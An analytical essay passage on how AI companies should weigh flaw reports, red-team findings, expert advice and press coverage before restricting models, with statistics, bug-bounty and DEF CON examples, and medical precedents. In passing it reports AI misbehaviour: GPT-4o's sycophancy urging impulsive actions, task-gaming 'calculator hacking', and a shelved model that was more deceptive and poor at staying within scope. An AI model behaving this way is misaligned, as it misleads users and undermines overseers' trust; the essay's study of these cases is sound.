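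One failed attempt to reproduce a dangerous answer is weak grounds for dismissing the report. If a prompt produces a dangerous answer once in 1,000 tries, testers need about 3,000 tries for a 95% chance of seeing it. They also need the exact prompt the reporter used, since Angell and colleagues found that even innocent rewording can change the probability of harm by several orders of magnitude.

Cattell, Ghosh and Kaffee (2024), in *Coordinated Flaw Disclosure for AI*, propose a reporting procedure in which severity affects how much proof a reporter needs. They adapt it from software security, where researchers tell a vendor about a vulnerability privately and give it time to respond before they publish. The practice doesn't carry over exactly, because a statistical model is expected to make some mistakes. A spam filter's maker learns very little from one message that slips through, and even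 thousands may call for nothing more than new training data, but a method for getting messages past the filter is well worth reporting. Reports about models must therefore meet "statistical validity thresholds", which means showing the errors in a fair sample and not just in a collection of the worst replies. The procedure makes an exception for "not-even-once" incidents, which a developer would find unacceptable however rare they were, but leaves it to case-by-case judgement which incidents are that bad.

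Under their procedure, a reporter can begin with a single example. The company checks whether the example supports the claim and whether the behaviour violates the model card, a document that states the model's intended use and known limits. It may ask for more data or reject the report on statistical grounds. The reporter can then appeal to an independent panel, which may ask the company for its data and examine it in confidence. Without an appeal, the company could dismiss almost any report as unrepresentative, because often only the company can measure how frequently a failure occurs. When the problem lies in a common use that the model card leaves out, the panel weighs how severe and how common the harm is, and may advise the company to take interim measures.

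*To Err is AI* (McGregor, Ettinger and colleagues, 2024) describes a trial of this approach at the DEF CON hacking conference in August 2024. The 495 participants tested OLMo, an open model from the Allen Institute for AI, and submitted 200 reports. The judges most often rejected reports for showing one instance of a known kind of failure instead of a systematic flaw. They introduced a $50 reward for interesting single prompts, alongside $500 for systematic failures, but received so many one-off jailbreaks that they had stopped paying for those by the end of the first day. The software logged every prompt, so nobody could hide the attempts in which the model had behaved well. One participant showed that OLMo readily gave legal advice, some of it invented, and the judges changed the model card to rule out that use.

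Asking for systematic evidence makes sense when each failure does little harm, but much less sense when one failure could be disastrous. OpenAI's bounty covers prompt injection, in which an attacker's text hijacks a user's AI agent, only if the attack works at least 50% of the time. A post on the Effective Altruism Forum, *The potential value of AI safety bug bounty programs*, calls this threshold far too high, because a vulnerability can cause substantial damage even if it works in only one scenario. Even at a 1% success rate, an attacker who sends the text to a million agents would hijack 10,000 of them. However, the threshold only determines what OpenAI pays for, and OpenAI could still fix attacks that fall below it.

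### Why testing misses rare failures

Suppose a failure occurs once in a million conversations. In a billion conversations, it will occur about 1,000 times. If *p* is the probability of the failure in one conversation, the chance that a test of *n* conversations catches it at least once is

P(at least one) = 1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*.

If a failure occurs in one in a million conversations, a test of 10,000 conversations has about a 1% chance of producing it (1 − 0.999999^10,000). The company would need roughly three million test conversations for a 95% chance, and would also have to recognise the failure when it appeared. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) use a more general version of this formula, in which each query has its own probability of going wrong. They note that evaluation sets typically contain hundreds to thousands of queries, while deployed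 models process billions a day.

OpenAI has tested on a much larger scale. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) take real ChatGPT conversations with an earlier model, have the new model write the next reply, and count the failures. They analysed about 1.3 million conversations across four releases. Their forecasts were generally within a factor of two to five of the rates they later observed, but they predicted 1.7 cases of "calculator hacking", a way of gaming a task, per 100,000 conversations and found 35.2. The threshold they set in advance for detecting new kinds of misaligned behaviour was about 30 in a million, so a one-in-a-million failure would be thirty times too rare to meet it. Williams and colleagues say that traditional stress tests remain crucial for such risks, and *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box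 Language Models* (2026) also notes that simulated deployment loses resolution as events become rarer.

Some methods can estimate the risk of rare failures from smaller samples. Angell and colleagues sample replies from a deliberately unsafe version of a model and reweight them to match the original model. With 500 replies, they can estimate a probability of around one in 10,000. Jones and colleagues extrapolate from the riskiest queries in a small test. When they used 900 queries to forecast the risk at 90,000, 86% of their forecasts about misuse were within a factor of ten of the actual risk.

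Both methods require somebody to specify in advance which behaviour to look for, and a report can do that. The nurse cannot know how often the chatbot gives kidney patients the wrong dose, but once the nurse has shown that this can happen, the company knows what to measure.

### Weighing one report

A report is genuine if the model causes the harm described, under the conditions described. Suppose, for illustration, that 5% of reports of a certain kind are genuine, and that testers who rerun the prompts reproduce the problem for 90% of genuine reports and 5% of mistaken ones. Testers can seem to reproduce a mistaken report if, for example, they misread a safe dose as dangerous or test the model without the product's filters. A reproducible case therefore doesn't prove that the model can fail unless the testers are right about what they have reproduced.

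Out of 1,000 such reports, 50 are genuine and testers reproduce 45 of them. The other 950 are mistaken, and testers seem to reproduce about 47 or 48 of those. The probability that a reproduced report is genuine is therefore

(0.05 × 0.90) / (0.05 × 0.90 + 0.95 × 0.05) = 0.045 / 0.0925 ≈ 49%.

Reproduction has raised the probability almost tenfold, but the report is still about as likely to be wrong as right. Whether to act on it depends on the stakes. Let H be the harm that a restriction averts if the report is genuine, and C the cost of the restriction if it turns out to be needless. With probability *p* that the report is genuine, acting is worthwhile when *p*H is greater than (1 − *p*)C, which is the same as

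*p* > C / (C + H).

| Stage | Probability that the report is genuine | Act if H is more than |
|---|---|---|
| The report arrives | 5% | 19 times C |
| Testers reproduce the problem | 49% | 1.1 times C |
| Testers fail to reproduce it | 0.6% | 180 times C |

Rerunning the reported prompt is usually quick, and the result greatly affects whether a restriction is justified, so a company should nearly always try it before restricting anything. The exceptions are reports of harm so severe that even a few hours' delay matters.

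If H were a million times C, this formula would justify acting on a one-in-a-million chance that the report was genuine, and anybody could get a model restricted by describing a terrible enough catastrophe. But because catastrophes are easy to describe, the share of the most alarming reports that are genuine may be far below 5%. A company can also require some minimum of evidence, such as a transcript that a specialist finds plausible, however bad the alleged harm is.

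A temporary measure lowers C because users stop losing out once the company finds that the report was mistaken. Suppose a restriction makes users lose 1 unit of benefit a day and would avert 10 units of harm a day if the report is genuine. If the restriction lasts a year, H is 3,650 and C is 365. That ratio of 10 is too low to justify acting on a report with a 5% chance of being genuine. If the company instead restricts the model for three days while it checks, and keeps the restriction only if it confirms the report, C falls to 3 and H hardly changes.

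That makes temporary measures look better than they are, because the company could also leave the model unchanged for three days while it checks. Compared with that option, the restriction averts only three days of harm, or 30 units, and the ratio is 10 again. So acting before the check is finished makes sense only if enough harm would occur during the check. Reversibility matters most here, because a correction made next week can fix a false statement about a film star's age but can't help a patient who has already died.

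A narrower measure lowers C under either comparison. When Google withdrew Gemma from AI Studio but left it available to developers, the public could no longer ask the model about real people there, and most of the uses it was built for were not disrupted. The withdrawal of Fable 5 looks much worse by this standard. Everyone lost the model for nearly three weeks, so C was high. If Anthropic was right that other public models already offered the same capability, H was low, because people who wanted to misuse it could use those models instead.

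### How medicine treats single cases

Drug regulators have faced this problem for much longer. Trials of a new medicine may be too small to reveal a rare side effect, so the first sign is often a doctor's description of one patient.

Onakpoya, Heneghan and Aronson (2016), in *Post-marketing withdrawal of 462 medicinal products because of adverse drug reactions*, studied how much evidence supported decisions to withdraw medicines from sale. They searched medical databases, regulators' websites, World Health Organization records and reference books for medicines withdrawn between 1950 and 2014. They excluded herbal and over-the-counter products and those withdrawn for commercial reasons. For each medicine, one of them graded the best evidence available before the first withdrawal, using a five-level scale from reasoning about mechanisms up to systematic reviews, and another checked the grade.

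In 330 of the 462 withdrawals (71%), the best evidence was case reports. Only 27 withdrawals rested on randomised trials and 6 on systematic reviews. Deaths were among the reasons in 114 cases. *Delays in the post-marketing withdrawal of drugs* (Onakpoya, Heneghan and Aronson, 2015), an earlier review of 95 medicines linked to deaths, also found that case reports were the most common evidence. But reliance on case reports has declined, from 85% of withdrawn medicines launched in the 1950s to 35% of those launched between 2000 and 2008, although the later group included only 26 medicines.

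These figures show that regulators often act without statistical proof, but not that they were right to. The review covers only medicines that were eventually withdrawn, and it doesn't show how many case reports led nowhere or how many of the withdrawn medicines were safe. Some withdrawals may have been mistaken, since 179 of the 462 medicines were withdrawn in only one country. Regulators also didn't usually act on the first report. The median gap between the first reported reaction and the first withdrawal was six years, or three for medicines launched after 1960. The category of case reports is also broader than its name suggests, since it includes case series and case-control studies.

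AI companies can check a report more safely than drug regulators can. A doctor who suspects that a drug damaged a patient's liver can't ethically give it to a hundred more people to find out, but a company can rerun a prompt thousands of times without hurting anybody. That weakens the case for acting on an unchecked report. A medicine also usually treats only a few conditions, while a chatbot has many uses, so withdrawing the whole model over one bad answer would take it away from people using it for unrelated tasks.

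The better lesson from medicine is that withdrawal is only one of several responses. *Characteristics of drug safety alerts issued by the Spanish Medicines Agency* found that about a third of alerts led to restrictions on a medicine's use and that almost half of the medicines had their official product information updated, while withdrawal tends to follow for only about 5% to 7% of the drugs concerned. Onakpoya and colleagues recommend that authorities run formal studies sooner and consider temporary suspensions or restrictions. Similarly, a chatbot's developer could add a warning or filter one kind of question while testers establish how common the problem is.

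### The cost to users who never complained

Critics of hurried restrictions can object that this still gives too little weight to other users, who lose something useful whenever the company overreacts. Onakpoya and colleagues describe similar harms in medicine, where a contentious withdrawal can take an effective drug away from patients and damage public confidence in medicines generally.

A restriction can do a lot of harm even when the report behind it is genuine. Suppose the failure that occurs 1,000 times in a billion conversations is a dangerous answer about doses. If 1% of conversations concern doses, a filter that blocks them all stops 10 million conversations, or 10,000 for each dangerous answer it prevents. If the error arises only in questions about kidney disease, which are 1% of questions about doses, a filter on those alone stops 100 conversations for each dangerous answer. Blocking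 100 conversations to prevent one potentially fatal answer is easy to defend, but blocking 10,000 is harder, particularly if some of those users then guess at the dose or follow worse advice from somewhere else. In the formula, H should therefore be the harm averted minus the harm the restriction does to users even when the report is right.

Companies are likely to underestimate the harm these restrictions do. Someone injured by a bad answer may sue or talk to a reporter, but someone who got a refusal usually closes the window and never learns what the answer would have been. The harm also accumulates: a company that receives a hundred alarming reports a year and adds one small filter for each will end up with a much less helpful model, even though each filter may have seemed worthwhile when it was added. That is a strong reason to give temporary measures an expiry date and to assess each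 new restriction together with those already in place.

The person who asks for a restriction should not be the one who estimates its downsides, because other people will bear most of them. This is not a reason to ignore severe reports.

### Whose idea of severity?

A more fundamental objection is that severity is a value judgement, so a company that claims to act on severity is acting on someone's values, perhaps the reporter's. The judges at DEF CON faced this problem. McGregor and colleagues write that whether a reply was harmful sometimes depended on why the user wanted it, and that some depictions of religious figures are illegal or taboo in one culture and celebrated in another. Longpre and colleagues acknowledge that deciding what counts as a reportable flaw involves value judgements, and that others may dispute the view of risk built into their categories.

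The objection is partly right. Specialists can determine whether a dose would kill a patient, whether the damage is permanent and how many people one failure could affect without agreeing about ethics, because these are mostly factual questions. But no fact settles how many refused questions are as bad as one injury, or whether insulting a religion is worse than censoring a cartoonist. Comparing H and C requires a common scale, and choosing that scale is a moral decision.

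People with very different values agree that death and permanent injury are severe harms. A company can limit emergency action on a single report to harms of this kind and publish a list of them in advance, so that neither a reporter nor an anxious executive can redefine severity to suit the case. The company would still read and answer a complaint about a blasphemous image, but would handle it through the slower process for making lasting rules, where people who disagree about blasphemy could debate it.

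Such a list leaves out serious harms that not everyone recognises. A minority may suffer greatly from something that most people consider trivial, and under this rule its members would have to wait. The company could reduce that risk by asking people from different groups and countries to rate the same failures, and by adding any that one group consistently rates as grave and irreversible, even if the average rating is low.

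## What expertise entitles testers and specialists to

Most users don't know enough to rate the severity of a failure, so companies turn to experts, who can know very different things. Suppose a chatbot keeps agreeing with a man who believes that his neighbours are spying on him. A red-teamer may have found that this model grows more agreeable as a conversation gets longer. A psychiatrist may know little about the model but a good deal about what constant agreement does to someone with delusions. Neither kind of knowledge makes someone an expert on whether the model should contradict the man, end the conversation or alert somebody. That depends on how much his safety matters compared with his privacy and with the needs of a novelist who wants help with a paranoid character.

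### What each kind of expertise supports

A tester who knows how models fail has a strong claim to be heard and a fairly strong claim to trigger a temporary measure. Before restricting a model, a company needs to know whether the failure is real, whether it will recur and whether a filter would stop it. A good tester can answer those questions, and the company can check the answers by rerunning prompts, so it learns over time which testers to trust. This knowledge is less useful for deciding on a lasting rule. A tester can warn that users will get round a proposed rule by rewording their questions, but that does not settle whether the rule is worth having.

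Specialists in a field such as medicine or law can judge how much damage an answer would do, which testers often cannot. Majumdar, Pendleton and Gupta (2025), in *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming*, note that most employees who do red teaming have limited proficiency in linguistic, historical, legal or ethical matters. When a specialist warns of a failure and a tester reproduces it, there is a good case for a temporary restriction. The specialist's facts also exclude some lasting rules, such as any that would let the model recommend a fatal dose.

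A specialist's view deserves limited deference, partly because specialists meet an unusual sample of people. In April 2026, the American Psychological Association surveyed more than 1,200 psychologists about their patients' use of chatbots. According to Hindustan Times' *The three chatbot behaviors that can drive humans to delusional thinking*, 36% said patients had become dependent on a chatbot, and 15% said patients had developed distorted thinking or delusions. Those answers are good evidence that the harm occurs, but they don't show how common it is among users in general, most of whom never see a psychologist.

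Specialists can also misjudge how their knowledge applies to a chatbot. Ren, Cheon and Li (2025), in *Organization Matters*, interviewed an engineer in China whose company was building an AI therapy product. The psychologists the company invited knew their assessment questionnaires well but did not know how generative AI works. The questionnaires were sound, but users often felt confused or dissatisfied when an AI sent them, and the company shortened the questionnaires.

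Judgement about which values should take priority is harder to treat as expertise. Some people reason about values more carefully than others, or know more about the lives a rule will affect, and they deserve a hearing for that. But a company cannot rerun a prompt to find out whether privacy matters more than safety, so it has no comparable way to check who judges values well. A judgement about values also does not justify a temporary measure without evidence of urgent harm. Majumdar and colleagues give ethicists the task of pointing out conflicts over values, which is a more modest job than resolving them.

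One sentence often mixes these kinds of expertise. A psychiatrist who tells a company that its chatbot should never discuss suicide is predicting what such conversations do to patients and also deciding that the benefit to everyone else matters less. The company can ask separately what would probably happen under each possible rule and which rule the psychiatrist would choose, because a psychiatrist has special authority only on the prediction.

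### Knowing better and being in charge

Estlund's objection explains why even excellent experts should not settle the rule. He accepts that some political decisions are better than others, and that some people are better at identifying them. He denies that this knowledge entitles them to rule, and calls the inference the expert/boss fallacy. For example, a doctor may be right that a patient should stop drinking without having the right to throw out the patient's wine.

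Estlund argues that authority is legitimate only if its justification is acceptable from every reasonable point of view, and reasonable people disagree about who the experts are. They can also suspect that a well-informed group shares a bias that does more harm than its knowledge does good, even if nobody can yet identify the bias. For example, a team of young engineers might be excellent at finding jailbreaks but never notice that a model's answers are condescending to old people.

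Defenders of expert influence can reply that experts only advise. A red-teamer or a psychiatrist tells the company what is wrong, and the company decides what to do and answers for the decision. Majumdar and colleagues similarly describe red teaming as a way of learning how a system could fail, after which an organisation need not address every risk identified.

That reply works when the company makes the decision itself and is accountable to someone for it. If its staff approve whatever a trusted adviser recommends, the adviser in effect has the authority. If the company is accountable to nobody, expert advice may improve its decisions but doesn't resolve Lazar's doubt about the company's own authority. The reply also doesn't help advisers whom the company ignores, and the documented cases suggest that being ignored is the more common problem.

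### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI has described in unusual detail how it ignored some of its own testers. According to OpenAI, a candidate model goes through several checks before release. Automated evaluations score it on mathematics, coding, chat and personality. Safety evaluations can block a launch, but at the time they dealt mostly with direct harm by malicious users. Experienced model designers on the staff also spend time talking to the model, which OpenAI informally calls "vibe checks". Then a few users try it in an A/B test, which compares their ratings and habits with those of people using another version.

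The April update to GPT-4o combined changes to the way the model used feedback, memory and recent data, including an additional reward signal from users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Each change had looked beneficial on its own. OpenAI's early assessment was that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy, the tendency to tell users what they want to hear. The user ratings probably made sycophancy worse because people sometimes prefer an agreeable reply.

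The automated evaluations generally looked good, and users in the A/B test seemed to like the model. None of OpenAI's pre-launch evaluations tracked sycophancy, although its staff had been discussing the risk for a while. The testers did not name sycophancy either. Some were more concerned about a change in the model's tone and style, and some said that its behaviour "felt" slightly off. OpenAI had to decide whether to withhold an update with good test results because of a few people's impressions, and it chose to launch.

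The rollout began on Thursday 24 April and finished on Friday. The new version not only complimented users but also validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them towards impulsive actions. By Sunday, OpenAI could see that something was wrong, and it began the rollback on Monday 28 April. It later said that the launch was the wrong decision and that it should have listened more closely to the testers. It promised to consider blocking launches over hallucination, deception, reliability or personality problems, and to block them because of qualitative signals even when A/B tests look good. It also promised evaluations for sycophancy and an optional "alpha" phase in which users could try some models early and give feedback.

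Willison thinks OpenAI's biggest mistake was to trust the automated evaluations and A/B tests over the vibe checks. That seems right on the facts OpenAI gives. A few trained people noticed something that the ratings of many users had concealed and, in part, caused. Their warning also avoids Estlund's objection. OpenAI's Model Spec already discouraged sycophancy, so the testers would have been holding the company to its own rule. And a delay would have left users with the model they already had, which imposes much less on them than taking something away.

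The case cannot show how often such warnings are right. Suppose a company's testers reviewed 20 launches, two of which turned out badly, and disliked the feel of both. If they also disliked 3 of the 18 good ones, their warnings were right 2 times in 5. If they disliked 12 of the good ones, their warnings were right 2 times in 14. A single correct warning is consistent with either record. People remember it because the launch failed, and they rarely write publicly about an update that felt slightly off and then worked well.

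How much the testers' record matters depends on what they ask for. Under the rule for weighing a report, a delay requested by testers with the better record is worthwhile if the harm it would avert is more than 1.5 times the harm a needless delay would do. For testers with the worse record, the ratio has to be more than 6. Even testers with the worse record might justify a week's postponement, because it does users so little harm, but they could not justify cancelling an update for good based on a feeling. A company could find out which record its testers have by writing down each tester's verdict before every launch and comparing it with what happened afterwards.

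A vague warning can also lead to a measurement. Once testers or users have pointed to sycophancy, a company can measure how often it occurs. OpenAI later said that sycophantic replies had fallen from 14.5% to less than 6% in GPT-5, Hindustan Times reported. With such a measurement, the company no longer has to choose between numbers and impressions when judging sycophancy, but it will face that choice again with the next unfamiliar problem.

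OpenAI has since held back a model, but in circumstances that did not test its promise. In September 2026 it shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to launch in October. CNA's *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests* (2026) attributes the decision to concerns that researchers raised during internal testing. According to Rai (2026), in *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*, OpenAI's head of safety systems, Saachi Jain, said the model fell short on staying within its authorised scope and on telling users what it had done. Free Press Journal's *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor'* adds that the model did worse than its predecessor on two safety evaluations, so evaluation results also supported the researchers' concerns. The harder case, in which the results look good and only the testers object, has not publicly come up again.

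### Testers without much power

OpenAI's testers were experienced designers whose views had a formal place in the launch process. Many testers have much less standing. Ren and colleagues interviewed 17 people in China who test generative AI or work closely with those who do, including company employees, contractors and university researchers. Eleven described testing that began only after developers had built the software, and four described testing just before release. Fixing a serious problem at that stage is expensive and delays the product, so managers have a reason to hope that testers find nothing.

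Some managers apparently tried to influence the tests. One contractor recalled that on the fifth day of a test, the boss hinted that the blue team, the engineers who defend the system, ought to win. Another contractor's team got into the back end of a weather-prediction system and paused the sensors that fed it. The leaders were furious and ordered the attacks to stop, although the defenders could not fix the flaw. Ren and colleagues call this organisational resistance.

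They also describe inertia, in which testers who work closely with developers start to think like them and attack the model only where the developers expect it. An independent team would help, but the teams in these interviews were often small and junior. On one government project, six junior testers faced seventeen senior engineers. Another red team consisted of four part-time interns. Ren and colleagues describe the work as marginalised labour, and one interviewee said that managers had gradually shifted the job of checking AI-generated pornography to women after men complained about how it affected them. Most companies offered no formal psychological support.

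These interviews do not show how common such treatment is. Ren and colleagues found some participants through other participants, more than half had tested models for less than a year, and people with a grievance may be more willing to talk. Companies in other countries may also behave differently. Testers generally had little power, but at least one red team, after learning to mass-produce convincing misinformation with ChatGPT, ended up leading the exercises instead of the blue team. Still, it is hard to find a tester in these accounts who imposes personal preferences on a company that can't resist.

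They suggest that a right to be heard has to begin before the report, because a tester has nothing to report if a manager stops an embarrassing test. The right should therefore cover finishing an agreed test and recording the result where someone other than the product's manager will read it. Majumdar and colleagues add that the organisation should then track each finding, rank it by risk, fix what it decides to fix and check that the fix has caused no new problem. They write that red teaming is merely performative without those steps.

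### Who decides what to look for

Testers mostly find what someone has asked them to look for. One person Ren and colleagues interviewed helped test a chatbot for the government. He received a list of four to five thousand sensitive terms, compiled by government agencies and by firms that monitor public opinion online, and wrote prompts to see whether the chatbot would produce them. He used his skill to write the prompts, but the people who compiled the list had already made the important decision about what the chatbot must not say.

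A company can have a more cynical reason for letting regulators define harm. An engineer at an online retailer told Ren and colleagues that the firm aimed to be the second least compliant company in AI safety, because regulators would punish only the worst. The study's participants gave vague and inconsistent answers when asked whom their tests protected, and few had drawn on research with users.

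Public test sets contain similar decisions, though less visibly. In *Red Teaming LLMs as Socio-Technical Practice*, Alvarado Garcia, Wan and colleagues (2026) interviewed 22 people who design or use collections of prompts for red teaming. They also compared four of the best-known collections and found that each defines harm differently. One defines it by human raters' judgments of the replies, another by whether the model broke its own safety constraints, a third by whether a jailbreak succeeded, and the fourth by a standard list of categories such as violence and hate. A cruel joke that breaks no rule could count as a failure in the first collection but not in the second.

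The people who write the prompts also affect the result. Alvarado Garcia and colleagues point out that most such collections come from institutions in the Global North and rely on English prompts. They cite research in which language models assigned less prestigious jobs and harsher criminal judgements to speakers of African-American English than to speakers of standard American English. A red team that writes only in standard English would miss this difference, however skilled it was. Estlund's objection concerns this kind of shared blind spot.

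The experts' role in defining failures also weakens the defence that they merely advise. A company's managers may weigh every finding fairly and still decide badly, because the definitions have excluded some failures before anyone reports them. Publishing the definitions would let outsiders see what the tests leave out. Inviting affected people to add to them would help more, if those people have some say in the result. Alvarado Garcia and colleagues cite earlier work showing that such consultations tend to collect people's views without giving them any power over decisions.

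A tester's finding is still a matter of fact. If a prompt produces instructions for a weapon, it does so regardless of the tester's background. But values affect which prompts the tester tries and which results the company calls failures.

### Clinicians who advise OpenAI

OpenAI's work on mental health is the largest attempt documented here to build specialists' knowledge into a deployed model. *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) describes a network of nearly 300 physicians and psychologists who have practised in 60 countries. More than 170 of them did at least one task, such as writing ideal replies, analysing the model's replies, rating their safety or commenting on the general approach.

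Psychiatrists and psychologists then compared more than 1,800 replies from the new GPT-5 and earlier models in serious situations.

| Kind of conversation | Fewer undesired replies than GPT-4o, as clinicians rated them | Replies that met OpenAI's guidelines, as its software scored them: previous GPT-5, then new GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|
| Psychosis, mania and similar | 39% | 27%, then 92% |
| Suicide and self-harm | 52% | 77%, then 91% |
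| Emotional reliance on the model | 42% | 50%, then 97% |

OpenAI also estimated that replies falling short of its guidelines had become 65% to 80% less common in real use. For psychosis and emotional reliance, the clinicians' ratings show a smaller improvement than the automated scores. The two sets of figures do not contradict each other, since they compare the new model with different predecessors. The clinicians' ratings are the better evidence, because the automated scores measure compliance with guidelines that OpenAI wrote and outside experts reviewed. A fall of 39% still leaves about three-fifths of the undesired replies, though OpenAI chose the test conversations for their difficulty.

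Pairs of clinicians reached the same verdict on a reply 71% to 77% of the time. They would have agreed 50% of the time if each had rated a random half of the replies as undesirable. A company that consults only one psychiatrist about a reply may therefore get an answer that another would reject, so it has reason to consult several before writing a lasting rule. The risk of disagreement is a weaker reason to delay a temporary measure when one psychiatrist sees a danger of death.

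OpenAI has since retired GPT-4o, despite protests from users who were attached to it. It has also consulted more than 80 licensed experts about a new benchmark. Digital Trends reports that in long simulated conversations about self-harm, newer models followed OpenAI's safety policies in roughly 99% of replies, compared with 86% for an earlier model. Outside studies also found progress. Researchers at City University of New York and King's College London found GPT-5.2 substantially safer than GPT-4o, and the nonprofit lab Transluce found GPT-5.6 Sol less likely to reinforce possible delusions.

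Other outside tests are less reassuring. Becker's Behavioral Health's *ChatGPT Health missed suicide-crisis alerts in high-risk cases* describes a study of a separate OpenAI product. In the study, the product showed crisis alerts in some lower-risk scenarios but not in some higher-risk ones. It also understated the urgency of more than half of the scenarios that physicians judged to be emergencies. The company Mpathic tested models from several developers using 300 role plays about suicide, designed by 50 licensed clinicians. The models generally handled explicit statements of risk better than less clear ones, according to Axios' *AI chatbots struggle with subtle mental health cues* (2026).

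These results make it likely that specialists' knowledge improved ChatGPT, although none of them isolates the clinicians' contribution from OpenAI's other changes. They also don't show how much power the clinicians had. Georgetown Law's *What Would It Take for AI Companies to Reduce AI Sycophancy Risks?* (2025) asks whether experts chosen by the company are independent, whether they can change the company's behaviour when their advice conflicts with its plans for making money, and whether they help with training or only judge the finished model.

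The question about timing has a partial answer. Clinicians wrote ideal replies, and OpenAI trains its models partly on ideal replies, so their work may well have entered training. In a later post about recognising risk from context, OpenAI says that experts from the network helped inform decisions about when ChatGPT should create safety summaries and how long the model should take earlier context into account. Those are decisions about design, so the experts had some influence over it. But in all of this work the clinicians were helping OpenAI do something it had already decided to do, so the work doesn't show whether they were independent. We could see that only if they wanted something OpenAI did not.

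### When the advisers said no

In October 2025 OpenAI introduced a council of outside advisers on well-being, which it had described in *Building more helpful ChatGPT experiences for everyone* as a source of expertise to inform its work. Within hours, the company's chief executive, Sam Altman, announced that ChatGPT would allow erotic conversations for adults. The announcement surprised OpenAI's staff, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's own wellbeing advisors warned against erotic mode*.

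The council met OpenAI's representatives in January 2026. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI's Bid to Allow X-rated Talk Is Freaking Out Its Own Advisers*, which carries a Wall Street Journal investigation based largely on unnamed sources, says that members had already expressed strong reservations and that OpenAI told them it was going ahead with X-rated chats. The members unanimously opposed this, warning that users could become emotionally dependent on the chatbot and that minors would find ways to access the chats. One said that OpenAI risked creating a "sexy suicide coach".

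In early March OpenAI postponed the feature, then put it on hold indefinitely later that month. The Decoder's *OpenAI halts "Adult Mode" as advisors, investors, and employees raise red flags* cites a Financial Times report that attributes this to the concerns of employees and investors, who saw a poor balance of risk and reward. The council's warnings may also have had some effect, since OpenAI wanted to wait for long-term research on sexually explicit chats and emotional attachment, which is close to what the council had been worried about. In September 2026 the feature still had no launch date, according to Crítica's *ChatGPT avalia liberar opção de conteúdo para adultos* (2026).

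The council's objection combined claims that deserve different amounts of deference. The claim that minors would get in was about how the system fails, and OpenAI's own figures supported it. Its age-estimation software had at one point misclassified about 12% of minors as adults. With roughly 100 million users under 18 each week, that would be about 12 million people. The warning about dependence was a clinical prediction. Psychologists know more about such predictions than product managers do, but long-term evidence for this one was lacking. Together, the two claims made a strong case for postponing the feature until the age check worked and someone had studied the risk of dependence.

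They did not make the case for a permanent ban. Whether adults should be free to have erotic conversations with a chatbot is partly a question about liberty, and psychologists' expertise does not settle that question, even if eight of them agree. Some of OpenAI's staff worried that a ban followed the same logic as older bans on topics such as LGBT content. OpenAI was entitled to disagree with its council on this point. It was a poor judge of the other two points, though, because Altman had suggested that explicit content would increase growth and revenue, and the council had no power to make the company wait.

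## Journalists and public exposure

The public knows that OpenAI's advisers opposed erotic chats because The Wall Street Journal reported it. An adviser can usually warn only the company, but a journalist can warn its users, investors and regulators at once. Companies often change a model soon afterwards. Whether they are right to do so depends partly on whether the story helped them understand the problem or only made them want to be rid of it.

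### Evidence and pressure

A news story can give a company evidence and reasons it lacked, such as a transcript or the account of someone it had never heard from. It can also put pressure on the company to act, because users may leave and legislators may call hearings. Most stories do both, but only the evidence is relevant to whether a change is right.

Suppose a company takes into account only a share *s* of the harm its model does to users, but the whole cost of restricting the model, since restrictions lose it business. Coverage adds a further cost, R, to doing nothing. As before, *p* is the probability that the report is genuine, H the harm a restriction would then avert, and C the cost of a needless one. The company acts when

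*sp*H + R > (1 − *p*)C.

Let *s* be one-twentieth, C be 1 and H be 10. A report with a 5% chance of being genuine does not justify a restriction, because the expected harm (0.5) is less than the expected loss from restricting (0.95). A report that testers have reproduced, with a 49% chance of being genuine, easily justifies one (4.9 against 0.51). Without coverage, this company acts on neither report, because it counts the expected harm as only 0.025 for the first and 0.245 for the second. If a front-page story adds an R of 1, the company acts on both.

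So pressure can make a careless company do the right thing, but it is just as effective when the report is mistaken. Pressure is easiest to defend when the company has ignored good evidence. Even then, users have reason to accept the restriction because of the evidence, not the pressure, since R is a loss to the company and not to them.

### What moved the rules of social networks

Journalists have criticised social networks for much longer than they have criticised chatbots, so there is enough history to look for a pattern. A group of political scientists and communication scholars collected news articles about Facebook, Twitter and YouTube from 26 influential American and British outlets, published between January 2005 and January 2021. They kept 19,560 that dealt with the companies themselves and named one in the headline. Software trained on hand-labelled examples classed about a third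 of these as negative. They then used an archive of old web pages to date 252 substantial changes to the companies' terms of service, community guidelines and privacy policies.

The researchers applied survival analysis, which medical researchers use to study how long patients live after a treatment. Here it measures how long a company's rules last before it changes them. The hazard is the rate at which companies change rules that have lasted so far. The researchers counted the negative articles since each platform's last change, on the theory that criticism accumulates until the company responds and then starts again from zero.

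Each additional unit of accumulated negative coverage was associated with a 6% higher hazard of a policy change (a hazard ratio of 1.06). If that ratio held, ten units would be associated with a 79% higher hazard (1.06^10 ≈ 1.79). Sustained criticism therefore predicted change, with any one story making little difference. The association was strongest in the first three months after the previous change and lasted until about the 32nd week. It held after the researchers controlled for total coverage, reports of regulatory action and recent changes by competitors. Surprisingly, more coverage of regulatory action was associated with fewer policy changes (a ratio of 0.87).

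The study can't show that the criticism caused the changes. It also didn't account for what the changes were about, so a company that newspapers attacked over privacy might have rewritten its rules on nudity. Negative stories about a company's policies and strategic decisions predicted change no better than negative stories in general. If newspapers influenced companies mainly by explaining what was wrong with their rules, stories about rules should have been the stronger predictor. The result therefore fits the pressure explanation slightly better.

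*The New Governors*, a 2018 study by the legal scholar Kate Klonick based on interviews and internal documents, gives a fuller account of how outsiders influenced these rules. Governments used national law and informal requests. YouTube blocked content only in the country whose law it broke. When Facebook had to comply with such a law, it removed the content worldwide, so one government's demand could change what everybody saw. Outside groups met with the companies to work out best practices on hate speech, and a member of one such group told Klonick that the companies reviewed content sooner when the group flagged it.

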